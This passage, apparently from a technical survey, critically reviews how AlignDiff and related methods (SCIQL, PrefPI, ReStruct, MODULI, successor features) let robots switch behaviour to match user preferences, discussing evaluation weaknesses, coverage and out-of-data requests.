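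These scores probably fell below the level of guessing because evaluators could answer "None" for any clip whose level they couldn't determine, even for all three. On the project's website, Dong and colleagues show baseline clips of the walker in which leg preference doesn't visibly change, and clips of a baseline humanoid that cannot walk at all. "None" is a sensible answer to both. A robot that moved faster when asked to slow down would also score below guessing, and a count of the "None" answers would distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the low scores show that people could not see the requested differences or saw them in the wrong order. They don't measure how badly the robots moved.

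Human labels did worse than scripted ones on the area measure but 11 points better on the ordering test, which is a good reason not to compare the two area averages directly. Dong and colleagues conclude that human labels add an intuition that scripts lack. The evidence for this comes mainly from the walker, where accuracy rose by 24 points; it rose by 10 on the hopper and hardly changed on the humanoid. Adding humanness doesn't explain the walker's improvement, because evaluators were about as accurate on humanness as on the walker's attributes overall.

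One possible reason is that people and scripts measure different things. A script can define stride as the maximum distance between the feet, so a walker that falls with its legs apart counts as having a long stride. The crowd workers were instructed to rate such a fall lower, and an evaluator watching the clips would probably agree with them.

The test is also easier than the requests that users are likely to make. The three levels are far apart, and evaluators look at only one attribute. A planner could pass by producing slow, medium and fast walks even if its speed at 0.5 were quite different from what the user meant. This may be why the humanoid did fairly well at ordering despite its poor area score. The humanoid collapses at its lowest humanness setting, which is easy to tell from walking.

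Nobody checked by eye whether the robot could satisfy several wishes at once, such as walking slowly and still looking human. The area measure covers combinations, but it relies on the learned judge. The evaluators also weren't asked whether they liked a clip, so the test measures whether people can perceive the requested attribute, not whether the profile captures what a user wants.

Dong and colleagues checked the questionnaire for bias by comparing the accuracy of men and women, and of people with and without experience of AI. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.82 and 0.89). They accept the hypothesis of no difference and conclude that the results are reliable.

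That conclusion doesn't follow. A non-significant test means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a moderate one. If each group had 1,080 questionnaires, the uncertainty would be about four percentage points either way. Each evaluator completed five questionnaires on average, so the uncertainty would be larger if one person's answers resemble each other. More importantly, both groups could share a bias. If a confusing instruction misled men and women equally, they would have the same accuracy.

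### Switching between targets

Dong and colleagues tested switching by running one walker for 800 steps with each method, always from the same starting state. They set targets for speed and torso height at the start and changed them after 200, 400 and 600 steps. The speed target rose twice and then fell, and the torso-height targets were 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.35. At 30 frames per second, the rate of the annotation videos, the walker had nearly seven seconds to settle after each change.

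This test uses the simulator's readings. Dong and colleagues looked up the actual speeds and heights that went with each strength in the dataset and plotted them beside the walker's movement. AlignDiff followed the changes quickly and accurately, while the baselines moved in the right direction but missed the targets by more. In one clip on the website, a baseline eventually reached different torso heights but took much longer to adapt.

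The result is a plot of one sequence of targets, so it doesn't show how reliably the walker switches. A useful summary would give the time the walker takes to settle, the error that remains, and the number of falls over many pairs of old and new targets. *HuMBLE* (2026) comes closer to this. It tests a humanoid controller with sudden changes of command over a grid of commands, and measures the remaining error as a fraction of the command. If the robot settles at 0.9 metres per second when the command is 1.0, the error is 10%. In *FMP* (2026), a simulated humanoid has to switch among 14 styles of movement every 5 to 10 seconds, about as often as AlignDiff's walker switches.

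Agents can also switch behaviours without a diffusion planner. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) ran a walker with the same five attributes for 1,000 steps and changed the targets every 200. Its policy, trained with temporal-difference learning, adjusted speed and torso height as requested. AlignDiff's advantage, if it holds up over more trials, is that it switches faster and more precisely.

The experimenters chose the targets in all of these tests, and no user changed their mind. Dong and colleagues present AlignDiff as a way to handle preferences that change over time, but their experiment tests how the agent responds to a new profile after somebody has already turned the change into numbers. A real user might not notice that their preference had shifted, or might not know which number to change.

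The demonstration with gaps and obstacles is closer to normal use, because the instructor watched the walker and adjusted the targets as it moved. The tasks came from the Bisk benchmark. Dong and colleagues show only selected moments from these runs and report no success rate. If the same instructor had also steered one of the baselines, we could tell how much of the success was due to AlignDiff rather than the instructor.

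### Coverage of the recorded behaviour

Coverage is the extent to which an agent can reproduce the variety in its training data. A walker could match medium speeds precisely and still have poor coverage because it can't walk slowly. To measure coverage for speed and torso height, Dong and colleagues drew target strengths evenly between 0 and 1, ran each method, and recorded the actual speed or height. They then divided the strengths and the measurements into equal intervals to form a grid, and calculated the share of runs in each cell.

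A good map has a band that rises from low speeds at low targets to high speeds at high targets. AlignDiff's map covered the same regions as the dataset's and filled some gaps between them. Dong and colleagues interpret the filled gaps as behaviour that the dataset doesn't contain.

That is plausible but not certain, because a mistake can also fill an empty cell. Suppose the recorded walkers move at either 1 or 3 metres per second, which correspond to strengths of 0.2 and 0.8. If AlignDiff produces a speed of 2 metres per second when the target is 0.5, it has generated a useful speed between the two. If it produces 3 metres per second for that target, it also fills a cell that was empty in the dataset's map, but only by repeating a recorded speed in response to the wrong request. One would have to check whether the new cells lie along the rising band and whether their movements differ from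 the recordings.

Another weakness is that the grid's physical range, as Dong and colleagues describe it, runs from the lowest to the highest value that the method itself produced. If a policy only walked at speeds between 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second, that narrow range would fill the whole grid. The maps can therefore be compared only by checking the physical units on their axes.

A single number can be easier to compare than a map. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) measures how often each kind of behaviour occurs in the data and in the agent's runs, then adds up the absolute differences between these frequencies. If half of the recorded walks are slow and half fast, and the agent walks slowly 80% of the time, the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Identical frequencies give 0, and behaviours with no overlap give 2. However, this number doesn't show whether the agent walks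 slowly when the user asks it to, so a measure of matching is also needed.

A wide controllable range can conflict with keeping styles separate. In experiments with a simulated humanoid, *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) compared ways of combining five style preferences during training. The method that kept the styles most cleanly separate also had the smallest controllable range. AlignDiff's coverage maps show one attribute at a time, so they don't show whether the walker has to give up height or stride to reach a low speed.

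### Noisy recordings and fewer labels

Dong and colleagues then made the walker's training data worse by mixing in trajectories of random actions:

| | Conditioned imitation | Sequence modelling | Temporal-difference learning | AlignDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.319 | 0.338 | 0.455 | 0.634 |
| 20% random trajectories | 0.320 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.559 |
| 50% random trajectories | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.305 | 0.384 |

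They conclude that AlignDiff is the most robust. It had the highest score at every noise level, but its score also fell the most. At 50% noise it was 39% lower than on the original data, compared with 33% for temporal-difference learning and 6% for conditioned imitation. The imitation policy's score had little room to fall, since on the original data it was already about what a robot that ignored the user might get. The final score matters more than the decline when choosing a method. At 20% noise AlignDiff still scored higher than any baseline did on the original data, but at 50% it did not.

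The noise here is bad movement in the recordings. The test does not cover careless or biased answers from annotators, which would distort the attribute scales instead.

Reducing the number of comparisons had a smaller effect. On the hopper, AlignDiff scored 0.628 with 10,000 labels, 0.621 with 2,000 and 0.526 with 500. A script produced all of these labels, and the hopper's two attributes, speed and jump height, are easy to measure. With human labels for humanness, performance would probably drop sooner, since humanness was the only attribute on which the walker's strength model clearly got worse with fewer labels. The hopper's drop to 0.526 could also understate how much worse the behaviour became, if a strength model trained on 500 labels scored its own planner's behaviour.

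Some of the smaller experiments are less conclusive than they look. Replacing the attribute tokens and their encoder with a simpler network reduced the walker's score from 0.621 to 0.544, but the simpler version's reported spread was 0.081, larger than the difference. Dong and colleagues say they tested the number of denoising steps on the walker, but their result for 10 steps, 0.628 ± 0.026, is identical to the hopper's main result. Their result for 5 steps, 0.621 ± 0.023, is identical to the walker's main result, which used 10 steps. If somebody copied a number into the wrong row, the test needs repeating to confirm that 5 steps work about as well as 10.

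Other groups don't seem to have rerun these tests. The later experiment with a faster version of AlignDiff came from Dong's own group. *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024), a review of the field, describes AlignDiff's results as superior without retesting them, and Petitbois and colleagues don't discuss AlignDiff among the earlier methods for controlling style. Rerunning the tests on other kinds of task would require new attributes and new recordings. In *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) object that existing alignment methods often require engineers to design attributes for each environment. They instead train a reward model to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of an agent, which avoids the list of attributes but leaves the user without a number to change.

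## Requests for behaviour that is rare or absent in the training data

A preference profile is a list of numbers, so a user can easily ask for behaviour that isn't in the agent's training data. If each of the walker's five attributes has ten levels, there are 100,000 combinations, about as many as there are trajectory segments in the walker's dataset. Those segments come from only 32 policies, so most combinations are probably missing. AlignDiff's coverage maps can't show this because each map covers a single attribute.

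A request can go beyond the data in three ways:

- **A rare combination.** The recordings include slow walks and long strides, but hardly any slow walks with long strides.
- **An unrecorded starting point.** The walker has fallen over and the user asks for a fast run, but every recorded run began with the walker on its feet.
- **A new behaviour.** The user wants a longer stride than any in the dataset. AlignDiff's scale stops at 1, the highest score in the data, so the profile has no number for this.

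### Rare combinations of familiar attributes

Diffusion models can sometimes combine familiar elements in new ways. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car on roundabouts where the other traffic was either all cars or all bicycles, then tested it in mixed traffic. Their diffusion planner crashed roughly half as often as standard reinforcement learning methods. In a maze, the planner drew paths through new combinations of three waypoints. But it had difficulty with elements that never appeared in training.

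This is only weak evidence about the walker, because speed and stride length both depend on the same legs, whereas a car and a bicycle can share a road without changing how either one moves. Guidance can also make the results worse. At AlignDiff's setting, it multiplies any error in the prediction for the requested profile by 2.5, and these errors are likely to be larger for rare profiles.

Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, recombine whole steps of a task instead of attribute strengths. Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a can in the bin and a mug on the shelf, and the user wants the can on the shelf. Their method, ReStruct, represents the task as a state machine with phases such as reaching and grasping, while a separate controller produces the detailed movements. It handles a new request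 in three steps:

1. A model that reads images and text turns the user's sentence into a logical formula, such as "pick up the red cube, and later the blue one". A program converts the formula into a second state machine, which accepts only sequences that satisfy it.
2. The program combines the two machines, which leaves only the paths that both allow.
3. It replays stored demonstrations through the combined machine and discards those that break the preference. The controller, which stays frozen, uses the remaining actions as examples.

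The replay matters because a plan can be logically valid but physically impossible. For example, an arm that grasps the can from above may not fit under the next shelf. When stacking cubes, the arm completed the task as requested in 98.4% of trials with replay and 14.1% without it.

Over five preferences in simulation, ReStruct averaged 70.9% on this measure, while π0.5, a large robot model given the preference as a written instruction, averaged 34%. On a real robot, ReStruct averaged 92.5%. One of the real tasks paired a red can with a blue bowl, a combination absent from the demonstrations. ReStruct succeeded in all 32 trials, and π0.5 in 44%.

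ReStruct suits preferences about which object to use, where to put it and in what order. But a request such as "walk more like a person" doesn't describe a sequence of events, so it has no obvious formula. The method also depends on the first model writing the right formula, and Pan and colleagues exclude new skills from its scope.

### States from which nobody recorded the requested style

AlignDiff chooses the plan that best matches the profile over the next 32 steps. If the walker has fallen and the user asks for a fast run, the best match might be to slide along the floor, because getting up is slow. To run, the agent has to get up first and accept a poor match while it does so.

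Petitbois and colleagues address this with Style-Conditioned Implicit Q-Learning (SCIQL), presented at ICML 2026. Their hand-written rules label each time step with a style based on a short window around it. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot simulated in two dimensions, one rule divides speeds from 0.1 to 10 into three equal ranges. The windows are short because a recording may start slowly and end fast, and a single label for the whole recording would teach the agent that the slow opening steps were examples of running fast.

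The program then relabels the data. It pairs each recorded action with a requested style $z$ drawn at random from the dataset, whatever style the action actually had. This lets it ask how useful the action of getting up would be to somebody who wanted a fast run. A network learns the answer from

$$Q(s, a, z) \leftarrow \mathbb{1}\{z = z_t\} + \gamma\, V(s', z)$$

The first term is 1 if the recorded label $z_t$ is the requested style and 0 otherwise. The second is the value of the next state $s'$, discounted by $\gamma = 0.99$.

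With this discount, running fast forever is worth 100 points. If getting up and accelerating takes 50 steps, the first movement towards getting up is worth about $0.99^{50} \times 100 = 61$ points, and lying still is worth nothing. No single recording has to contain the whole sequence. If one recording shows the robot getting up and another shows a standing robot starting to run, the value passes from the running recording to the getting-up recording through the states they share.

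The training loss penalises a value $V$ that is too low more than one that is too high, so $V$ is weighted towards the better recorded actions. The value estimates can therefore be based on sensible later choices without evaluating unrecorded actions. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, but gives more weight to those with a high advantage, meaning that they are worth more than $V$ for the requested style.

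Users usually want the robot to do its job as well. SCIQL therefore computes a second advantage, $A_{\text{task}}$, from an ordinary task reward, and combines the two through a gate:

$$A = A_{\text{style}} + \sigma(A_{\text{style}})\, A_{\text{task}}$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose one action has a style advantage of 2 and a task advantage of 1, and another has −2 and 6. Simple addition would favour the second action, by 4 to 3. With the gate, the first scores about 2.9 and the second about −1.3, because the gate counts only 12% of the task advantage when the style advantage is −2. A large enough task advantage can still outweigh a style disadvantage, because the gate shrinks the task advantage without removing it.

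Petitbois and colleagues tested SCIQL on an agent that draws circles, on HalfCheetah and on a simulated humanoid. The first four columns below give the percentage of time steps that had the requested style. The last column gives the task score without and with the gate.

| | Conditioned imitation | Imitation with relabelling | SCIQL | SCIQL with gate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles drawn on the spot | 58.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 6.6, 68.6 |
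| Circles after moving elsewhere | 58.9 | 67.2 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 7.9, 66.2 |
| HalfCheetah, one policy per recording | 51.2 | 58.0 | 78.0 | 78.1 | 47.6, 56.5 |
| HalfCheetah, recordings cut short | 52.1 | 57.4 | 78.0 | 60.8 | 47.0, 70.0 |
| HalfCheetah, policy changes midway | 52.0 | 31.7 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 50.6, 58.0 |
| Humanoid, starts upright | 89.1 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 19.1, 31.7 |
| Humanoid, starts lying down | 47.1 | 33.2 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 11.0, 15.9 |

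The case in the last row is the most similar to the fallen walker. SCIQL held the requested style 83.5% of the time, while relabelling without value learning did no better than a policy that ignored the request. Relabelling treats every action as a good way to reach any style that appears later in the same recording. If a recording shows a robot sprinting and then slowing down, the robot learns to sprint when the user asks for a slow walk. Value learning corrects this by giving sprinting a lower value, because it delays the slow walk.

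Some individual results were weaker than the averages. HalfCheetah kept a foot at the requested height only about half the time, though 100% is probably impossible because a running robot has to raise and lower its feet. When drawing circles on the spot, SCIQL turned in the requested direction 83% of the time, compared with 100% for conditioned imitation. Random relabelling makes the task harder without any benefit when the data already show each style from every relevant state. Petitbois and colleagues restored the best score by using the original labels.

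The gate mostly worked, but it failed on the HalfCheetah recordings cut short. With those recordings, the robot held the requested speed 96% of the time without the gate and only 48% with it. An engineer would need to check the gate on each dataset before promising users that a better task score won't change the style they asked for.

Such rules suit speed, height, posture and direction, but people still have to judge humanness. A strength model trained on human comparisons could sort windows into low, medium and high humanness. But the windows would have to be much longer, because AlignDiff's annotators judged clips of 100 steps, while most of SCIQL's rules cover only a step or two.

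Human labels would also contain mistakes. In a test on speed and body angle, SCIQL with 60% of its labels replaced by wrong ones still followed requests better than the other methods did with perfect labels. With three possible labels, the right one remains the most common until two thirds are wrong. But these mistakes were random. If people consistently label slow walks as gentle, SCIQL will learn to walk slowly when someone asks for a gentle walk.

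SCIQL also handles only one kind of style at a time. A user can switch from slow to fast without retraining, but cannot ask for "slow and upright" in one request, which AlignDiff's profile allows.

### Behaviour outside the data

Guidance alone can only take a fixed policy a short way beyond its training. *VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a robot arm that puts cables into a bag. When the cable lay just outside the training positions, guidance raised success from 29.6% to 63.0%. Farther away, the arm failed in all 12 trials with guidance and all 12 without it. The experiment tested unfamiliar positions rather than preferences, but a request for a new gait would probably meet the same limit, since guidance can't supply a skill that the policy lacks.

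Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, move the policy in stages instead. Their method repeats a loop:

1. The current policy generates a batch of clips.
2. The user picks the ones they like best. In the main simulations, these were the top 40%.
3. The system trains the policy on the preferred clips with a marker that identifies them, and on all successful clips so far without the marker.
4. Guidance amplifies the difference between the policy's predictions with and without the marker, and the guided policy generates the next batch.

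Suppose a robot arm lifts a cube to 10 cm on average, and the clips the user prefers average 11 cm. If the heights in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, ideal guidance at the weight of 5 used in the simulations shifts the average to 10 + 5 × 1 = 15 cm. Real policies shift less, but the next batch of clips still contains lifts that were very unlikely before, and the user can then prefer the highest of those.

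Rho and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, stronger guidance never lowers how much the user likes the average clip. But the proof doesn't cover how the policy reaches new behaviour. In the ideal formula, guidance only reweights trajectories that already have some probability, so it can't add new ones. New movements have to come from the network extrapolating beyond its examples, and only experiments can show whether it does this well.

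The experiments on a real arm started with π0.5, fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations of picking up a cube and placing it on a plate. Three loops with 50 labelled trajectories each raised the maximum height of the cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, enough to clear an obstacle. Three more loops added only 0.6 cm. In a separate run, 150 trajectories over five loops cut the time per task from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. A third run made the arm throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. Success stayed above 90% for most loops.

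In simulation, the arm became 25–38% faster after 400 trajectories. It lifted a bowl 65% higher after 320, and pushed a plate about twice as far in the preferred direction after 200. The paper's introduction gives larger shifts, from about 15 to 37 cm in height and from 4 to 12 cm sideways, which don't match these percentages. The early loops produced about half of the total change, and success mostly stayed above 90%. Shifting the behaviour further reduced success by 20–30%.

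Rho and colleagues also compared PrefPI with four other methods on three tasks, using equal numbers of preference labels. PrefPI produced the largest change in behaviour on two of the tasks. Imitating the preferred clips in each loop, without guidance, produced little change. On the third task, where the arm had to take a detour, a method that learned a reward model and then trained against it produced a larger detour and a higher success rate than PrefPI, whose success rate fell to about 30%.

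The starting policy for that task had almost no variety, with detours that averaged 1.90 cm and typically varied by only 0.02 cm. To test whether variety matters, Rho and colleagues trained two policies on demonstrations centred on a height of 15 cm. PrefPI reached about 24 cm with over 85% success when the demonstrations ranged from 12.5 to 17.5 cm, and about 20 cm with roughly 50% success when they ranged from 14 to 16 cm. PrefPI can therefore produce behaviour that is absent from the data, but it does much better when the data vary in the direction of that behaviour.

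In the main simulations, a program did the ranking by measuring time or distance, and Rho and colleagues don't say who ranked the real robot's clips. All of these preferences are easy to measure. A person choosing the most human-like walks would be less consistent, and might change their idea of "human-like" as the walks improved. PrefPI's loop could adapt to such a change because every round uses new choices, but the experiments don't test this.

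### Correcting a frozen policy

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects feedback by letting a person take over when the robot goes wrong. For each stretch of ten human actions, the system generates what the frozen policy would have done from the same starting state and treats the human's actions as preferred. It trains a separate preference model on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss, to score actions. While the robot works, the model nudges each planned action towards a higher score.

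The nudges need limits, so Tang and colleagues penalise the model for pushing too hard on the actions in these pairs, and for pushing at all near actions from expert demonstrations. Without the first penalty, success fell from 90.5% to 15% at the same guidance strength, and without the second it fell to 5%.

They tested the system on plugging in Ethernet, USB and SATA connectors and a charger. For each task, a person took control for two to five seconds in each of 50 episodes, which came to about two to four minutes of correction. Average success rose from 69% to 90.5%, compared with 84.5% when they retrained the policy on the same corrections. With ten episodes per task, average success was 78.5%.

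However, PreferenceFlow seems to select better actions from those the policy can already produce, rather than add new ones. When Tang and colleagues sampled five action sequences from the frozen policy and used the one with the highest score, the success rate was 92%, so the policy must already have been able to produce good actions. The preference, for the plug to go into the socket, is also one that every user shares.

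### What a new request costs

The methods differ in what they need after the user asks for something new:

| | What the user supplies | Training after the request |
|---|---|---|
| AlignDiff | Attribute strengths and a mask | None |
| SCIQL | A style from the trained list | None |
| ReStruct | A sentence about objects, places or order | None |
| PreferenceFlow | Corrections, 50 episodes per task in the main test | A preference model, with the policy frozen |
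| PrefPI | Choices among new clips, 150 in the lifting test | The policy itself, in every loop |

*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) steers a policy without retraining it, using a ranked list of costs, so that avoiding collisions, for example, can take priority over moving quietly. But somebody has to write each cost as a formula, which comparisons were meant to make unnecessary.

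Only PrefPI is designed to create behaviour that the starting policy almost never produces, and it is also the most demanding. A system should therefore find out what is missing before it asks a user to judge 150 clips. ReStruct has a natural check, because a request is beyond its repertoire if it leaves no complete path through the combined machine. AlignDiff could run a similar check because it already calculates how far its best plan is from the requested profile. If that distance stays large after the walker has had time to adjust, the system could search the recordings for similar profiles. If it finds some, the walker may just be in a bad starting position. If it finds none, the system could offer the nearest recorded gait or ask whether the user wants to spend time teaching it a new one.

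## Switching by changing the weights on several objectives

With weights, a user can tell the walker that humanness matters twice as much as speed, which AlignDiff's mask can't express. The preference profile gives each objective a weight, and the agent maximises the weighted sum of the rewards:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_m r_m$$

The weights are usually positive and add up to 1. The user can set them directly, or the system can infer them from the user's comparisons. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) lists changing preferences among five reasons to keep objectives separate instead of merging them into one fixed reward. If an agent has learned a policy for each trade-off, it can switch policies when the user's priorities change.

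### What a weight asks for

A weight on an attribute determines how much of the other objectives the agent should give up to get more of that attribute, whereas a target strength fixes the amount of it.

Suppose the walker earns $v$ points for walking at speed $v$ and loses $v^3/3$ points for the energy it uses. If speed has $\rho$ times the weight of energy, the agent maximises $\rho v - v^3/3$, and the best speed is $\sqrt{\rho}$. With equal weights, it walks at 1 metre per second. Doubling the weight on speed raises this to only 1.41, so the user has to quadruple the weight to double the speed. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that, in power production, doubling the reward for output need not double the output.

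With fixed weights, though, the walker's behaviour adapts to circumstances. If it steps onto sand, where walking at any speed takes four times as much energy, the same weights make it walk half as fast. With a target of 2 metres per second, it would try to maintain that speed. A target therefore suits a user who wants the walker to keep pace with a companion, while a weight suits one who wants to save the battery.

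A positive weight on speed always favours faster walking. To let users ask for a slow walk, engineers have to include an objective that slow walking improves, such as quietness.

### Behaviours that no weighting selects

Suppose the walker has three gaits, which score (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10) on speed and quietness. With a weight of $w$ on speed and $1 - w$ on quietness, their totals are $1 + 9w$, 5 and $10 - 9w$. The middle gait beats the first only if $w$ is below 4/9, and beats the third only if $w$ is above 5/9. No weight satisfies both conditions, but a target of (5, 5) selects the middle gait.

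All three gaits are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other available gait is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Pareto-optimal outcomes together form the Pareto front. The middle gait lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line between the two extremes. If it scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and any $w$ between 4/9 and 5/9 would select it.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested this on a version of Deep-Sea Treasure, a simple game whose Pareto front has a concave region. Learning with weighted sums had difficulty finding the solutions in that region. A non-linear score found more of them, and Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of trade-offs instead of reducing them to one number, found the most.

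Random choice seems to solve the problem. If the walker tosses a coin before each walk to choose between the two extreme gaits, it averages (5.5, 5.5), which is better on both objectives than the steady middle gait's (5, 5). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random. The example is consistent with this result because the middle gait is no longer Pareto-optimal on average once random mixtures are allowed.

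But each walk is still either loud or slow. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction for a commuter, who may want to balance travel time against cost over many trips or within each trip. The two goals need different methods. A household robot that is silent every other night has a good average but still wakes people on the remaining nights.

Weights also don't determine which mixture to use. At equal weights, both extremes and all mixtures of them score 5.5. The quiet gait scores highest at a speed weight of 0.49 and the fast gait at 0.51, so moving the slider slightly can make the robot jump from one extreme to the other.

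Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, keep the weights but replace the sum with a smoothed version of the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal outcome. If the ideal is (10, 10) and both weights are 0.5, the largest shortfall is 4.5 for either extreme gait and 2.5 for the middle one, so the middle one scores best. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions, each weighting has exactly one best trade-off, which changes continuously with the weights, and that every point on the front can be reached with some weighting. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but their neural version had the best average rank by hypervolume on eight simulated tasks. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the agent's trade-offs match or beat. For the three gaits, measured from (0, 0), the two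 extremes cover an area of 19, and adding the middle gait raises it to 35.

However, Kubo and colleagues apply their score to average results. The coin-tossing walker's average has a shortfall of only 2.25, so it still scores better than the steady gait. To favour balance in every walk, the system would have to score each walk before averaging, which would give the coin-tossing walker a shortfall of 4.5. AlignDiff effectively does this, because it compares each candidate plan with the target. But a weakness of targets is that a user who asked for (5, 5) won't get a gait scoring (6, 6) if one becomes available.

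### One policy for many weightings

The simplest way to handle many weightings is to give the policy the weights as an input and train it on randomly drawn weightings, as Kubo and colleagues do. The network then has to generalise to weightings it hasn't seen. *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (Capone, Falorsi and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by having the network learn a set of basic action patterns and blend them according to the goal. A simulated four-legged robot trained to walk in eight directions could then walk in directions between them with only a limited loss of performance. Directions are a favourable case, because moving in a direction between two known ones is usually sensible.

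Successor features separate what a policy does from how much the user values it. Let $\phi(s)$ be the list of rewards for the separate objectives in state $s$. The successor features of a policy $\pi$ are the totals it can expect to collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1})\Big], \qquad Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

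As before, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The second formula gives the policy's value under any weights $w$ as a dot product, the sum of each total multiplied by its weight.

Suppose a brisk gait scores 90 points for speed and 10 for quietness, and a gentle gait scores 20 and 80. With daytime weights of (0.7, 0.3), the brisk gait is worth 66 and the gentle one 38. With nighttime weights of (0.2, 0.8), they are worth 26 and 68. The system can calculate the new values without further training or walking.

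But the dot product only evaluates policies that already exist. Under equal weights, both stored gaits are worth 50, while a third gait that collects 65 points on each objective would be worth 65. Revaluing the stored gaits wouldn't reveal this third gait, so finding the best policy for new weights needs a further step.

One such step is generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the resulting policy performs at least as well as any of the stored policies. It can do better, because the agent can switch policies partway through. But the further the new weights are from the nearest weights used in training, the weaker the guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible policy.

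### Weightings left out of the training data

*MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when an offline dataset lacks recordings for some weightings. It comes from the group behind AlignDiff and uses a similar diffusion planner, conditioned on the weights and on a target return for each objective.

No trajectory can satisfy a request for both the highest speed and the lowest energy use in the dataset. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare each trajectory only with others recorded under nearly the same weights, so a requested return of 1 means the best result seen near that weighting. This assumes that similar weights lead to similar behaviour. In the example with three gaits, the assumption fails at equal weights, where the neighbours include both extremes and the request again becomes an impossible (10, 10). The neighbourhoods in the paper are very narrow, so this should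 affect few weightings.

To handle weightings missing from the recorded data, a second network, the slider, learns to predict how the diffusion model's output changes as the weights change. If the recorded speed weights stop at 0.7 and the user asks for 0.9, the planner starts from its prediction at 0.7 and adds the slider's output times 0.2, the difference between the two weights, at each denoising step. This is linear extrapolation, so it should work best when the requested weights are close to the recorded ones.

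The tests used six simulated robot tasks. Five had two conflicting objectives, such as speed and energy saving, and one had three. Yuan and colleagues removed 30% of the recordings, either as three gaps in the range of weights or as 15% from each end. They then ran the agent on 501 evenly spaced weightings, or 325 for the task with three objectives. The table shows the error on the missing weightings when the remaining recordings came from expert policies, measured as the average squared distance, in thousands, between the returns the agent achieved and the best returns predicted for those weights. The baseline is the better of two methods that imitate recorded actions.

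| | Gaps, baseline | Gaps, MODULI | Ends, baseline | Ends, MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 1.10 | 0.22 | 1.37 | 2.42 |
| Swimmer | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Walker | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 0.28 |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1.60 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 2.38 |

MODULI did best on all six tasks with gaps and on four of the six with missing ends. Its error was larger for missing ends than for gaps on every task, as expected, since a gap has recordings on both sides. A user with unusually strong priorities is therefore harder to serve than one whose priorities fall between familiar ones. The network that predicted the best returns was trained on the complete data and wasn't used in planning, so MODULI, unlike AlignDiff, couldn't raise its score by exploiting the network used to evaluate it.

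Hypervolume doesn't capture much of this difference. On the walker with gaps, MODULI's hypervolume was only 1% higher than the baseline's, although its error was 77% lower. A front with a hole can still cover nearly as much area as a complete one, but users whose weights fall in the hole get the wrong behaviour. Yuan and colleagues also ran MODULI without the slider on nine datasets with missing ends. The slider helped on most of them, though it extended the front only slightly beyond the recordings.

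### When the model contains a good behaviour but doesn't select it

Zero-shot reinforcement learning applies successor features to rewards that nobody specified in advance. The agent learns from recordings without rewards. It learns a list of features $\phi$ and a family of policies $\pi_z$, each trained to be best for the reward $\phi(s) \cdot z$. Researchers call the result a behavioural foundation model. When a user supplies a new reward $r$, the system finds the weights that reproduce it most closely on the recorded states, and runs the matching policy:

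$$z_r = \arg\min_z \; \mathbb{E}_s\big[(r(s) - \phi(s)\cdot z)^2\big]$$

This can fail if the features cannot express the reward, if the family contains no good policy for it, or if the formula selects the wrong policy from the family.

In principle, the features limit which rewards these methods can handle. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, study forward-backward learning, a leading method of this kind that learns the features and policies together. They prove that if there are fewer features than combinations of state and action, the model's value estimates can be arbitrarily wrong for some rewards. A real robot has infinitely many such combinations, so no finite list of features can rule out such errors for every request. The theorem doesn't show how often users would ask for one of those rewards. They also found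 that training was unstable because the features and policies depend on each other. Their simpler version learns features only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It performed 24% better on average across ten simulated domains.

The selection step is a separate problem, because a trained model can contain better policies than the one the formula selects. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) left the policies of four trained models unchanged and searched only over $z$, starting from the formula's value and adjusting it according to the reward the agent earned. Across 64 tasks, 45 of them with a simulated humanoid, performance rose by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes.

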